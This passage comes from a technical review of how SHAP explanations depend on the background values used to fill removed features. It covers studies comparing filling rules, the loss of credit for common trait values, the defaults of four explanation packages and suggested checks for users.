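In a linear model, the Gaussian baseline's credits are the coefficients multiplied by random noise, so ranking the credits by size roughly follows the coefficients. The coefficients are also a good guide to how much damage random noise will do. Haug and colleagues instead attribute the baseline's success to the fact that much natural data follows a bell curve. But their baseline centres the noise on the explained instance, so it produces values near that instance rather than values typical of the whole dataset.

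Two of the datasets, on crime and on defendants, contain categorical columns. Haug and colleagues kept these columns after finding that leaving them out didn't significantly change the test results. Coincidences in these columns could still distort attributions, because the test averages over everyone in a dataset, and F1 may barely change if a feature loses credit for people who have a common value.

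### Scoring against the conditional average

Olsen and colleagues compared about 20 ways of estimating conditional Shapley values, including marginal filling. Their simulations used eight normally distributed features, which let them calculate the true conditional Shapley values and measure each method's average distance from them. They used 1,000 rows for training and explained the predictions for 250.

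Marginal filling was among the more accurate methods when the features were independent, but it was often the worst when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. This follows almost directly from how accuracy was measured, because marginal filling estimates a different quantity from the one used as the reference when features are correlated. The features were continuous, so exact coincidences would have been extremely rare. Olsen, Glad and colleagues repeated the simulations with skewed data in *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods* and got similar results, although the methods were often less accurate for extreme rows, which have few similar rows to learn from.

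The true values are unknown for real data, so there Olsen and colleagues scored each method by how close its value function came to the original prediction:

$$\text{score} = \text{average over } S \text{ and } x \text{ of } \bigl(f(x) - v(S)\bigr)^2$$

The average covers every coalition except the empty and the full one. Lower is better, and the scores are comparable only within a dataset.

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine | Census income |
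|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal filling | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Generative network | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate model for each coalition, best of five types | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Surrogate network, following Frye and colleagues | 1.320 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |

The gap is widest for the abalone dataset, where every pair of continuous measurements has a correlation above 0.775. A shell's length nearly determines its diameter, so a conditional fill will usually be close to the original value.

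That closeness improves the score. If the fill restores the original value, $v(S)$ equals $f(x)$ and the error is zero. Take again the linear model that adds 10 points for a trait that 95% of people have, and suppose the trait is independent of the other features. In coalitions that remove only the trait, marginal filling gives it an average value of 0.95. The squared error is 0.25 for people with the trait and 90.25 for people without it, or 4.75 on average. Dropping the matching background rows, the repair that cancels the $1-\pi$ discount, always replaces the trait with its opposite. The squared error is then 100 for everyone, about 21 times the average under marginal filling.

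Olsen and colleagues chose the score because the true conditional average minimises it, so it suits comparisons of conditional estimators. It can't show whether a feature has lost credit it should have had. They also note that the score measures error in the value function rather than in the credits, and that errors in different coalitions may cancel in the Shapley formula. In their simulations, though, methods ranked very similarly by the score and by error in the credits.

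Conditional filling can also score worse than marginal filling on the measure it is meant to do well on. The surrogate network did so on the wine and census data, and its score on the census data was worse by a factor of two. The best method for the census data needed about 35 days of processor time to explain the predictions for 162 people, compared with 70 minutes for marginal filling.

### Realism and coincidence

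Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, divide the error in estimates of conditional Shapley values into two parts. Write $\hat\phi_N$ for the estimate from $N$ rows, $\hat\phi_\infty$ for what the same method would give with unlimited data, and $\phi$ for the true conditional value. Then

$$\hat\phi_N - \phi = \underbrace{(\hat\phi_N - \hat\phi_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat\phi_\infty - \phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

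Observation bias comes from having too few rows. Structural bias comes from a wrong assumption, such as treating related features as independent, so more data won't reduce it. Reducing one usually increases the other. For example, a single fixed baseline has no observation bias because it estimates nothing from the data, but its structural bias can be large.

A common trait loses credit when the filled-in value coincides with the original, and this loss may not show up as either structural bias or observation bias. If all the features are independent, marginal and conditional filling are the same, so marginal filling has no structural bias. With enough rows, it also has almost no observation bias. Yet in a linear model, a trait that 95% of people have still gets only 5% of its coefficient, which is the correct attribution under this framework.

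Zhao and colleagues tested the filling rules on hourly bike rentals and on census records, using XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They trained a classifier to tell real rows from hybrid ones, and counted a hybrid as unrealistic if it scored below 0.3 for being real. The table shows their results. The last column is calculated rather than measured, and gives the share of fills that would coincide for someone with a yes-or-no trait that 95% of people have.

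| Filling rule | Unrealistic inputs, bike rentals | Unrealistic inputs, census | Coinciding fills for a common trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the range | 87% | 90% | 50% |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 76% | 69% | 95% |
| Marginal filling | 54% | 45% | 95% |
| Single baseline | 67% | 76% | 0% or 100% |

Uniform filling roughly halves the coincidences, but the classifier rejected nearly all inputs filled this way. Drawing each feature separately has no advantage over marginal filling here. It produces coinciding values just as often, because each feature keeps its own distribution, and it breaks up combinations of removed features that marginal filling takes from a single real row.

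The classifier learned to detect fakes from uniform hybrids only, so it probably detects those best. A more serious problem with using realism as a measure is that every coinciding value makes a hybrid more like the explained row, which is real. A rule that always put back the original values would produce no unrealistic inputs, but it would give every feature zero credit.

Zhao and colleagues next tested duplicate features by adding a "minutes per week" column to the census data, which already had hours worked per week. They required each method to give the two columns equal credit. Marginal filling, single-baseline filling and three other methods gave the minutes column no credit. A surrogate model gave credit to both columns, though not equally.

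This test favours conditional filling, which splits credit between duplicates by definition. When hours stay in the coalition, the right fill for minutes is its original value, so the test in effect requires the filled value to coincide with the original. Zhao and colleagues defend this standard with the example of an amount recorded in two units, where $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ always agree on such data. But for a prediction of 21, with both averages at zero, marginal filling splits the credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$ 20 to 1 in the first model and 2 to 19 in the second. This is a good reason to distrust the split as a fact about the world, though it does describe how each formula uses its inputs.

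The surrogate also handled rare values poorly. Zhao and colleagues added a column of random noise in which about one row in a thousand had a value near 10 instead of near 0. For those rare rows, the surrogate gave the noise high credit, probably because it had overfitted to their outputs. With 10,000 rows of census data, the surrogate's observation bias was still much higher than that of the other rules, whereas the bias of marginal filling had settled by 1,000 rows.

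### Fills that obey the rules of a database

Many tables come from databases in which one column determines another. *RelShap* (2026) fills removed features so that such relations still hold. In its example, a 35-year-old applicant has been refused a loan, and the table records both age and life stage. Marginal filling can combine the applicant's age with the life stage of a 63-year-old, producing a 35-year-old labelled "older". Kernel SHAP gave life stage an attribution of 0.23 and ranked it first.

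RelShap works out from the data that each age belongs to exactly one life stage, so when a coalition keeps the age of 35, RelShap sets life stage to "middle". In this example, the credit for life stage fell to exactly zero, and age moved to the top of the ranking.

Whenever age is kept, a fixed rule fills in the applicant's own life stage, so the coincidence rate for life stage must be 100%, though RelShap doesn't report one. This is the duplicate-feature problem again, with the rule in place of an estimated distribution. An optional mode also traces rows back to the original records. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so in this mode keeping age restores that person's employment status and total spending too. Every other feature then gets no credit for joining a coalition that includes age.

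The paper's main evidence is a test with a known answer. The model outputs 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus a term that depends on life stage but applies only when age and life stage contradict each other. No real row contains such a contradiction, so a good explanation should rank age above life stage.

| Method | Coalitions with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with marginal filling | 31.8% |
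| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap, which keeps fills near the training data | 5.1% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Only RelShap ranked age first for everyone, no matter how large the extra term was. Kernel SHAP did worse as the term grew because each contradiction changed the output more.

This test fairly demonstrates what impossible inputs can do, but RelShap could hardly fail it, because the model goes wrong only on contradictory inputs, which RelShap rules out. The test also makes the model rely on age, which determines life stage. If the model used only life stage instead, RelShap would split the credit equally between the two, as conditional filling does with duplicates, and marginal filling would better show which column the model uses.

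On nine further datasets, between 64% and 74% of the coalitions that standard methods evaluated produced impossible inputs, which broke at least one basic relation between columns. Respecting those relations changed roughly one of the three top-ranked features on average. The correct credits for real models are unknown, so these results don't establish which explanation is right.

According to the paper, a small dataset may contain relations that hold only by accident. Coinciding values make this problem more serious. If a column, such as exact account balance, has a different value in every row, it "determines" every other column. A method that enforced all of those relations would restore the whole row whenever the balance stayed in the coalition.

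### Yes-or-no features and categories

None of the studies reported here isolates the effect of coinciding values on features with only a few possible values. Olsen and colleagues came close, though unintentionally, when they explained the abalone predictions with and without the sex column. The generative network's scores were almost identical, at 1.180 and 1.182. But the researchers trained a new model each time, and their score is better when removed values are restored.

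Eight of the 14 features in the census data are categorical, including country of birth, which has 41 possible values. Exact matches should be common in such data, but several methods couldn't run on it. The Gaussian methods and the one that weights similar rows don't accept categories directly, and others ran out of memory or would have taken too long.

A direct test would keep the model fixed and vary how common a trait is in the background set, say from 50% to 95%, while leaving the other features as they are. If the trait doesn't interact with other features, its attribution for people who have it should fall to a tenth of its original value. It would be more interesting to measure how often this changes the order of the top few features in real models, which can't be worked out from the algebra alone.

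Knockoff imputation, proposed for SHAP in 2023, has a limit that can be calculated without an experiment. It fills the gap left by removed features with artificial values called knockoffs. These should differ from the originals as much as possible, but swapping any real features for their knockoffs must leave the overall distribution of the data unchanged. When a trait is common, few knockoffs can differ from the originals. If 950 of 1,000 people have the trait, 950 of the knockoffs must have it too. Even if all 50 knockoffs without the trait go to people who have it, 900 of the 950 people with the trait, or 94.7%, get their own value back.

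The same count applies to any rule whose fills have the trait as often as the population does, including marginal filling and, averaged over people, exact conditional filling. A more sophisticated model of the data therefore can't get below 94.7%. Only rules that depart from the real frequencies can, such as uniform filling or dropping the matching rows.

How a table stores categories also matters. Many models need a yes-or-no column for each category, so country of birth becomes 41 columns, of which 40 are 0 for any given person. If SHAP treats each column as a feature, an all-zeros baseline coincides with the person's values in all 40. Marginal filling has nearly the same problem with rare countries, because almost every background row also has a 0 in those columns. It can also create rows with two countries of birth or none.

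Treating the 41 columns as one feature avoids creating those impossible people, and the coincidence rate becomes the share of background rows with the same country. That rate is close to zero for someone from a rare country but still very high for someone born in the United States, since the data come from a US census. In a linear model, grouping doesn't change the total credit for country, because the credits of the 41 columns already add up to what the single feature would get.

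Like categorical columns, numerical columns can contain values that many rows share. In the census data, capital gains are zero for most people, and 40 is a very common answer for hours worked. A check for coinciding values should therefore include numerical columns.

### Values that were missing from the start

Real tables often have gaps before anyone computes an explanation, for instance because a patient never had a certain test. Filling these gaps is called imputation, and analysts often use the column's average. Imputation replaces an unknown value once, and the filled value becomes part of the row. A mean baseline in SHAP also fills in averages, but it replaces known values that SHAP has removed. Evidence that mean imputation distorts Shapley values is therefore not evidence about the mean as a SHAP baseline.

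Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, studied data from hospitals and monitoring stations that each fail to record certain features. They estimated how much each feature improves a model's accuracy overall, rather than explaining single predictions. They used marginal filling with the same background sample for every method they compared, so they couldn't have found a difference between SHAP baselines.

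Li and colleagues found that imputing the unrecorded features can be worse than discarding the incomplete sites. For a neural network that predicted patients' scores on a test of mental ability, the squared error of the Shapley values was 21.5 with mean imputation and 7.1 with only the 300 complete patients. In a simulation with a linear model, mean imputation and a more elaborate method that predicts each missing value from the others had almost the same error, 0.118 and 0.120. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a better imputer won't solve the problem. But they had made the features independent of one another within each site, so the other features held no information about the missing ones, and the elaborate method could do little more than fill in the average.

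In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) randomly deleted 20% to 80% of the values in several datasets, filled the gaps with various methods, and compared the resulting SHAP values with those from the complete data. On California house prices with 20% missing, the SHAP values had a squared error of 0.175 after mean imputation and 0.054 after the best method, which predicts missing values from the recorded ones. The method with the most accurate SHAP values did not give the most accurate price predictions.

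Their theoretical result connects imputation with SHAP baselines. In a linear model under marginal filling, a feature gets zero credit if someone has replaced its missing value in the explained row with the column's average. As more values go missing in the rows being explained, these zeros lower the feature's average importance. For a single patient, the zero may be reasonable, since nobody measured the value, but a patient whose measured result was average would get the same zero.

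## What software does by default and what users see

Many people who compute SHAP values never decide how to replace removed features. The software either uses a default or asks only for some rows of data, and that default or those rows determine which values will coincide.

### Defaults in four packages

The table shows what four widely used packages do by default. The package shap grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, and shapiq also measures interactions between features. Captum explains neural networks built with PyTorch, and Alibi, from the company Seldon, is built on shap.

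| Package and method | Default fill | Rows used | Yes-or-no columns for one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| shap, Kernel SHAP | Marginal filling from rows the user must supply | All rows supplied | Separate features |
| shap, general explainer given a table | Marginal filling | At most 100 | Separate features |
| shap, Tree SHAP without a background | Path-dependent mode | Training counts stored in the trees | Separate features |
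| shapiq, tabular explainer | Marginal filling | 100 | Separate features |
| Captum, Kernel SHAP | Zeros | One baseline | Separate features |
| Alibi, Kernel SHAP | Marginal filling from rows the user must supply | All rows supplied | Separate features unless the user groups them |

Captum's default is the riskiest for coinciding values. If the user doesn't supply a baseline, its *KernelShap* replaces removed features with zeros. This recreates the blood-sugar case, or amounts to mean filling if the user has standardised the inputs. Captum also evaluates only 25 coalitions by default, and a regression on so few can give a coinciding feature a small attribution by chance, so the problem won't always show up as an exact zero.

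For Kernel SHAP, the SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems and either a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. K-means groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. These options can give very different coincidence rates on the same data.

According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the software rounds each feature value of a centre in the k-means summary to the nearest value that occurs in that feature's column. For a yes-or-no trait, the centre therefore takes the value that most of its group has. Suppose 95% of people have the trait and the other 5% are spread evenly over the groups. Every centre then has the trait, so the coincidence rate rises from 95% to 100%, and people with the trait get no credit for it.

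According to the SHAP documentation, the general explainer's masker, the component that fills in removed features, samples 100 rows from any larger background. Someone who supplies 50,000 rows to be safe still gets 100 and may not notice. The sampling function uses a fixed random seed, so repeating the explanation normally reuses the same rows and can make the result look more stable than it is.

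Another SHAP masker, Partition, groups features by their correlation and has the same limit of 100 rows. It changes which coalitions count but still replaces removed features with background values, so a feature whose value matches every background row still gets an attribution of zero.

None of these defaults treats the yes-or-no columns for one category as a single feature, but Alibi has an option for this. According to the reference page for Seldon's *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers module*, users can group the columns before sampling or add up their credits afterwards. If the user asks Alibi to shorten the background, it draws random rows when there are groups and uses k-means when there aren't, so grouping the columns also avoids the rounding problem.

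*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* puts the step that splits a categorical feature into columns inside the function that SHAP explains. SHAP then removes the original feature as a whole, which has the same effect as grouping the columns. This method works with any package.

### How shap handles a feature that matches every row

Before evaluating any coalitions, Kernel SHAP compares each feature of the explained instance with the background data. It leaves out any feature whose value matches every background row and gives it an attribution of zero. If only one feature differs, that feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the reference output.

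This saves time, and the zero is correct for the chosen background. But Kernel SHAP doesn't test whether changing the feature would affect the prediction, and its output doesn't distinguish this zero from the zero it gives a feature the model doesn't use.

The table masker allows a similar shortcut in shap's other algorithms. It identifies the features that masking would leave unchanged, so an algorithm can skip rerunning the model when none of the masked features would change. Part of the software therefore already checks for coinciding values, but it does this to save computing time rather than to warn the user.

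Kernel SHAP can also produce exact zeros for an unrelated reason. Since version 0.47.0, its default setting has selected ten features and given all the others zero. In the census data, which has 14 features, at least four would get zero for every person, whatever the background. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* applied this setting to heart-rhythm records with 278 features, so each explanation had only ten non-zero credits. Two runs on the same patient shared only about a third of all the features selected in either run.

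### Redrawing the background

The main experiments in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measure how much the attributions change when someone repeats the calculation. The researchers trained five types of model on four datasets. Keeping each trained model fixed, they explained every test case five times, drawing a new background of 100 random training rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

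The table shows the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the most disagreement about the top three features. Reordering the same three features doesn't count as disagreement.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Income records | 8 | Not reported | 24% |
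| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records, the five runs did not all agree on the top feature for 67.7% of borrowers. In an extreme case from German Credit, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two runs had the same top three features. The applicant's number of existing loans ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. The median applicant in German Credit had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

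The credits usually changed little between runs, and the distance between runs almost never exceeded the study's reference level for random variation. Rankings changed because several features had similar credits, so a small shift could reorder them. Someone who reads only the top few reasons for a decision may therefore see different reasons from one run to the next.

Larger backgrounds reduced the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, it fell to almost zero when every run used all 313 training rows.

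German Credit still had 9% to 13% disagreement even when every run used the full training set as the background. Its 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them, so the choice of coalitions also varied. Give Me Some Credit has only 1,024 coalitions, which the budget covered, so the background was probably the main cause of disagreement there. The researchers are more cautious and don't attribute all the variation to the background, because they couldn't control all the randomness inside the software.

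More careful ways of choosing the background had mixed results. A method that picks 100 rows to represent the whole dataset lowered the disagreement about the top feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%. K-means gave very similar explanations each time, but they often disagreed with the explanation from the full training set. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons when the background came from k-means, and in 6% when it was made of random rows. The rounding described above may partly explain the k-means result, but the study didn't test this.

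Coinciding values could also contribute to the changes in ranking. In a linear model, take someone with a yes-or-no trait that a share $\pi$ of the population has. With $n$ random background rows, the standard deviation of the credit, relative to its mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{(1-\pi)\,n}}$$

With 100 rows, this is 10% for a trait that half the population has and 44% for one that 95% have. When 95% have the trait, about one background in eight has two or fewer people without it, and another one in eight has eight or more. The same person's credit for the trait can therefore differ fourfold between runs.

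The common trait's credit varies less in absolute terms because it is much smaller. If the coefficients are equal, the standard deviation for the 95% trait is less than half that for the 50% trait. Coincidence therefore doesn't increase the absolute noise in a credit, but it can make several credits so small and similar that modest noise changes their order.

This is plausible for Give Me Some Credit, where several columns count late payments and are zero for most borrowers. But the study doesn't report how often values coincide, and attributions can be small for other reasons. For instance, only 6.7% of these borrowers ran into serious arrears, so most predictions of risk are low to begin with. We therefore can't tell how much of the 49% is due to coincidence. A first step would be to compare how often rankings change for borrowers with common values and for those with rare ones.

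### What people make of the explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of fill matters to the people who read the explanations. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest attributions, along with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The layout was always the same, and participants didn't know which of eight filling rules had produced the explanation.

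The table compares the deletion scores with the participants' responses. The last three columns are odds ratios, adjusted for differences between participants and cases. A ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation in the confidence and correct-decision columns, and the average over all explanations in the clarity column.

| Filling rule | Deletion score (lower is better) | Rated clear | Higher confidence | Correct decision |
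|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zeros baseline | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean filling | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform over the range | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal filling | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional filling | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual rows | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Rows with selected model outputs | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

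The all-zeros baseline had the best deletion score, but participants found its explanations the most confusing. The baseline of rows with selected outputs had the best insertion score and concentrated credit on the fewest features, but participants found its explanations confusing too. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures predicted greater clarity or confidence.

No filling rule clearly improved decisions. Mean, conditional and counterfactual filling raised confidence the most, which worries Oliveira e Silva and colleagues because people may trust the model more without judging cases any better. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the all-zeros baseline, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

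The comparison between filling rules is also imperfect because some participants judged rough approximations of the SHAP explanations. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the SHAP values. The networks' top feature matched that of a much slower calculation 90% of the time for the all-zeros baseline, but only 63% for conditional filling and 53% for counterfactual rows.

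The study also didn't examine coinciding values. A feature that lost its attribution would usually drop out of the four-feature chart, so participants couldn't rate its clarity. Missing features might explain some of the confusion with the all-zeros baseline, but the cause might equally be the comparison of an applicant with someone whose age and income are zero.

### What to report and check

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions:

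1. The model and the output it explains.
2. What counts as a feature, including any grouping.
3. The baseline or background distribution.
4. The value function.
5. How the method chooses coalitions.
6. Which mathematical properties the method satisfies.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
8. Whether the attributions change when someone randomizes the model or its training labels.
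9. At least one test of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. The known problems that apply to the data and method.

They argue that different baselines answer different questions, so an attribution's dependence on its baseline is a failure only if the researcher doesn't say which baseline they used or presents the attribution as the definitive answer.

This is persuasive when the baseline is one familiar case, such as a house that sold nearby. With a background set, readers can get full disclosure and still learn little. "One hundred random training rows" satisfies the third item, but readers can't tell from it that 95 of those rows share the applicant's value. None of the ten items covers coincidence rates.

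Users can add three checks. These follow from the mathematics, and neither study tested whether they improve anyone's decisions.

The option that needs the least computation is to list $\pi$, the share of background rows with the same value, next to each credit. This takes one comparison per cell and no model runs. $\pi$ should be calculated from the background that the software used after any sampling or summarising. Matches should include near matches for numerical features and, for trees, rows on the same side of every split. In the moving company example, "male: 0.05, same value in 90% of comparisons" is much harder to misread than 0.05 alone.

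The second check is to recompute the credits with another background. A fresh random sample shows how much the ranking depends on the draw, but it will usually have about the same coincidence rates, so a check for lost credit needs background rows that differ from the explained instance on the suspicious feature. The other credits and the total will change too, so whether the feature still gets almost nothing matters more than the exact size of its new credit.

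The third is to look into every attribution that is exactly zero. In Kernel SHAP, the user should first raise the ten-feature limit to the full number of features, and then check whether $\pi$ is 100%. If it is, the user can quickly test the feature by changing its value in the explained instance and rerunning the model. For the man who lifts well, changing "male" to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, even though a baseline of $(1,0)$ gave "male" no credit.

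If the output doesn't change, the feature could still matter in combination with others. For example, if a model approves anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor, changing only one of these for an applicant who has both leaves the decision the same. The user would then have to change both together, or try the same change on other applicants.
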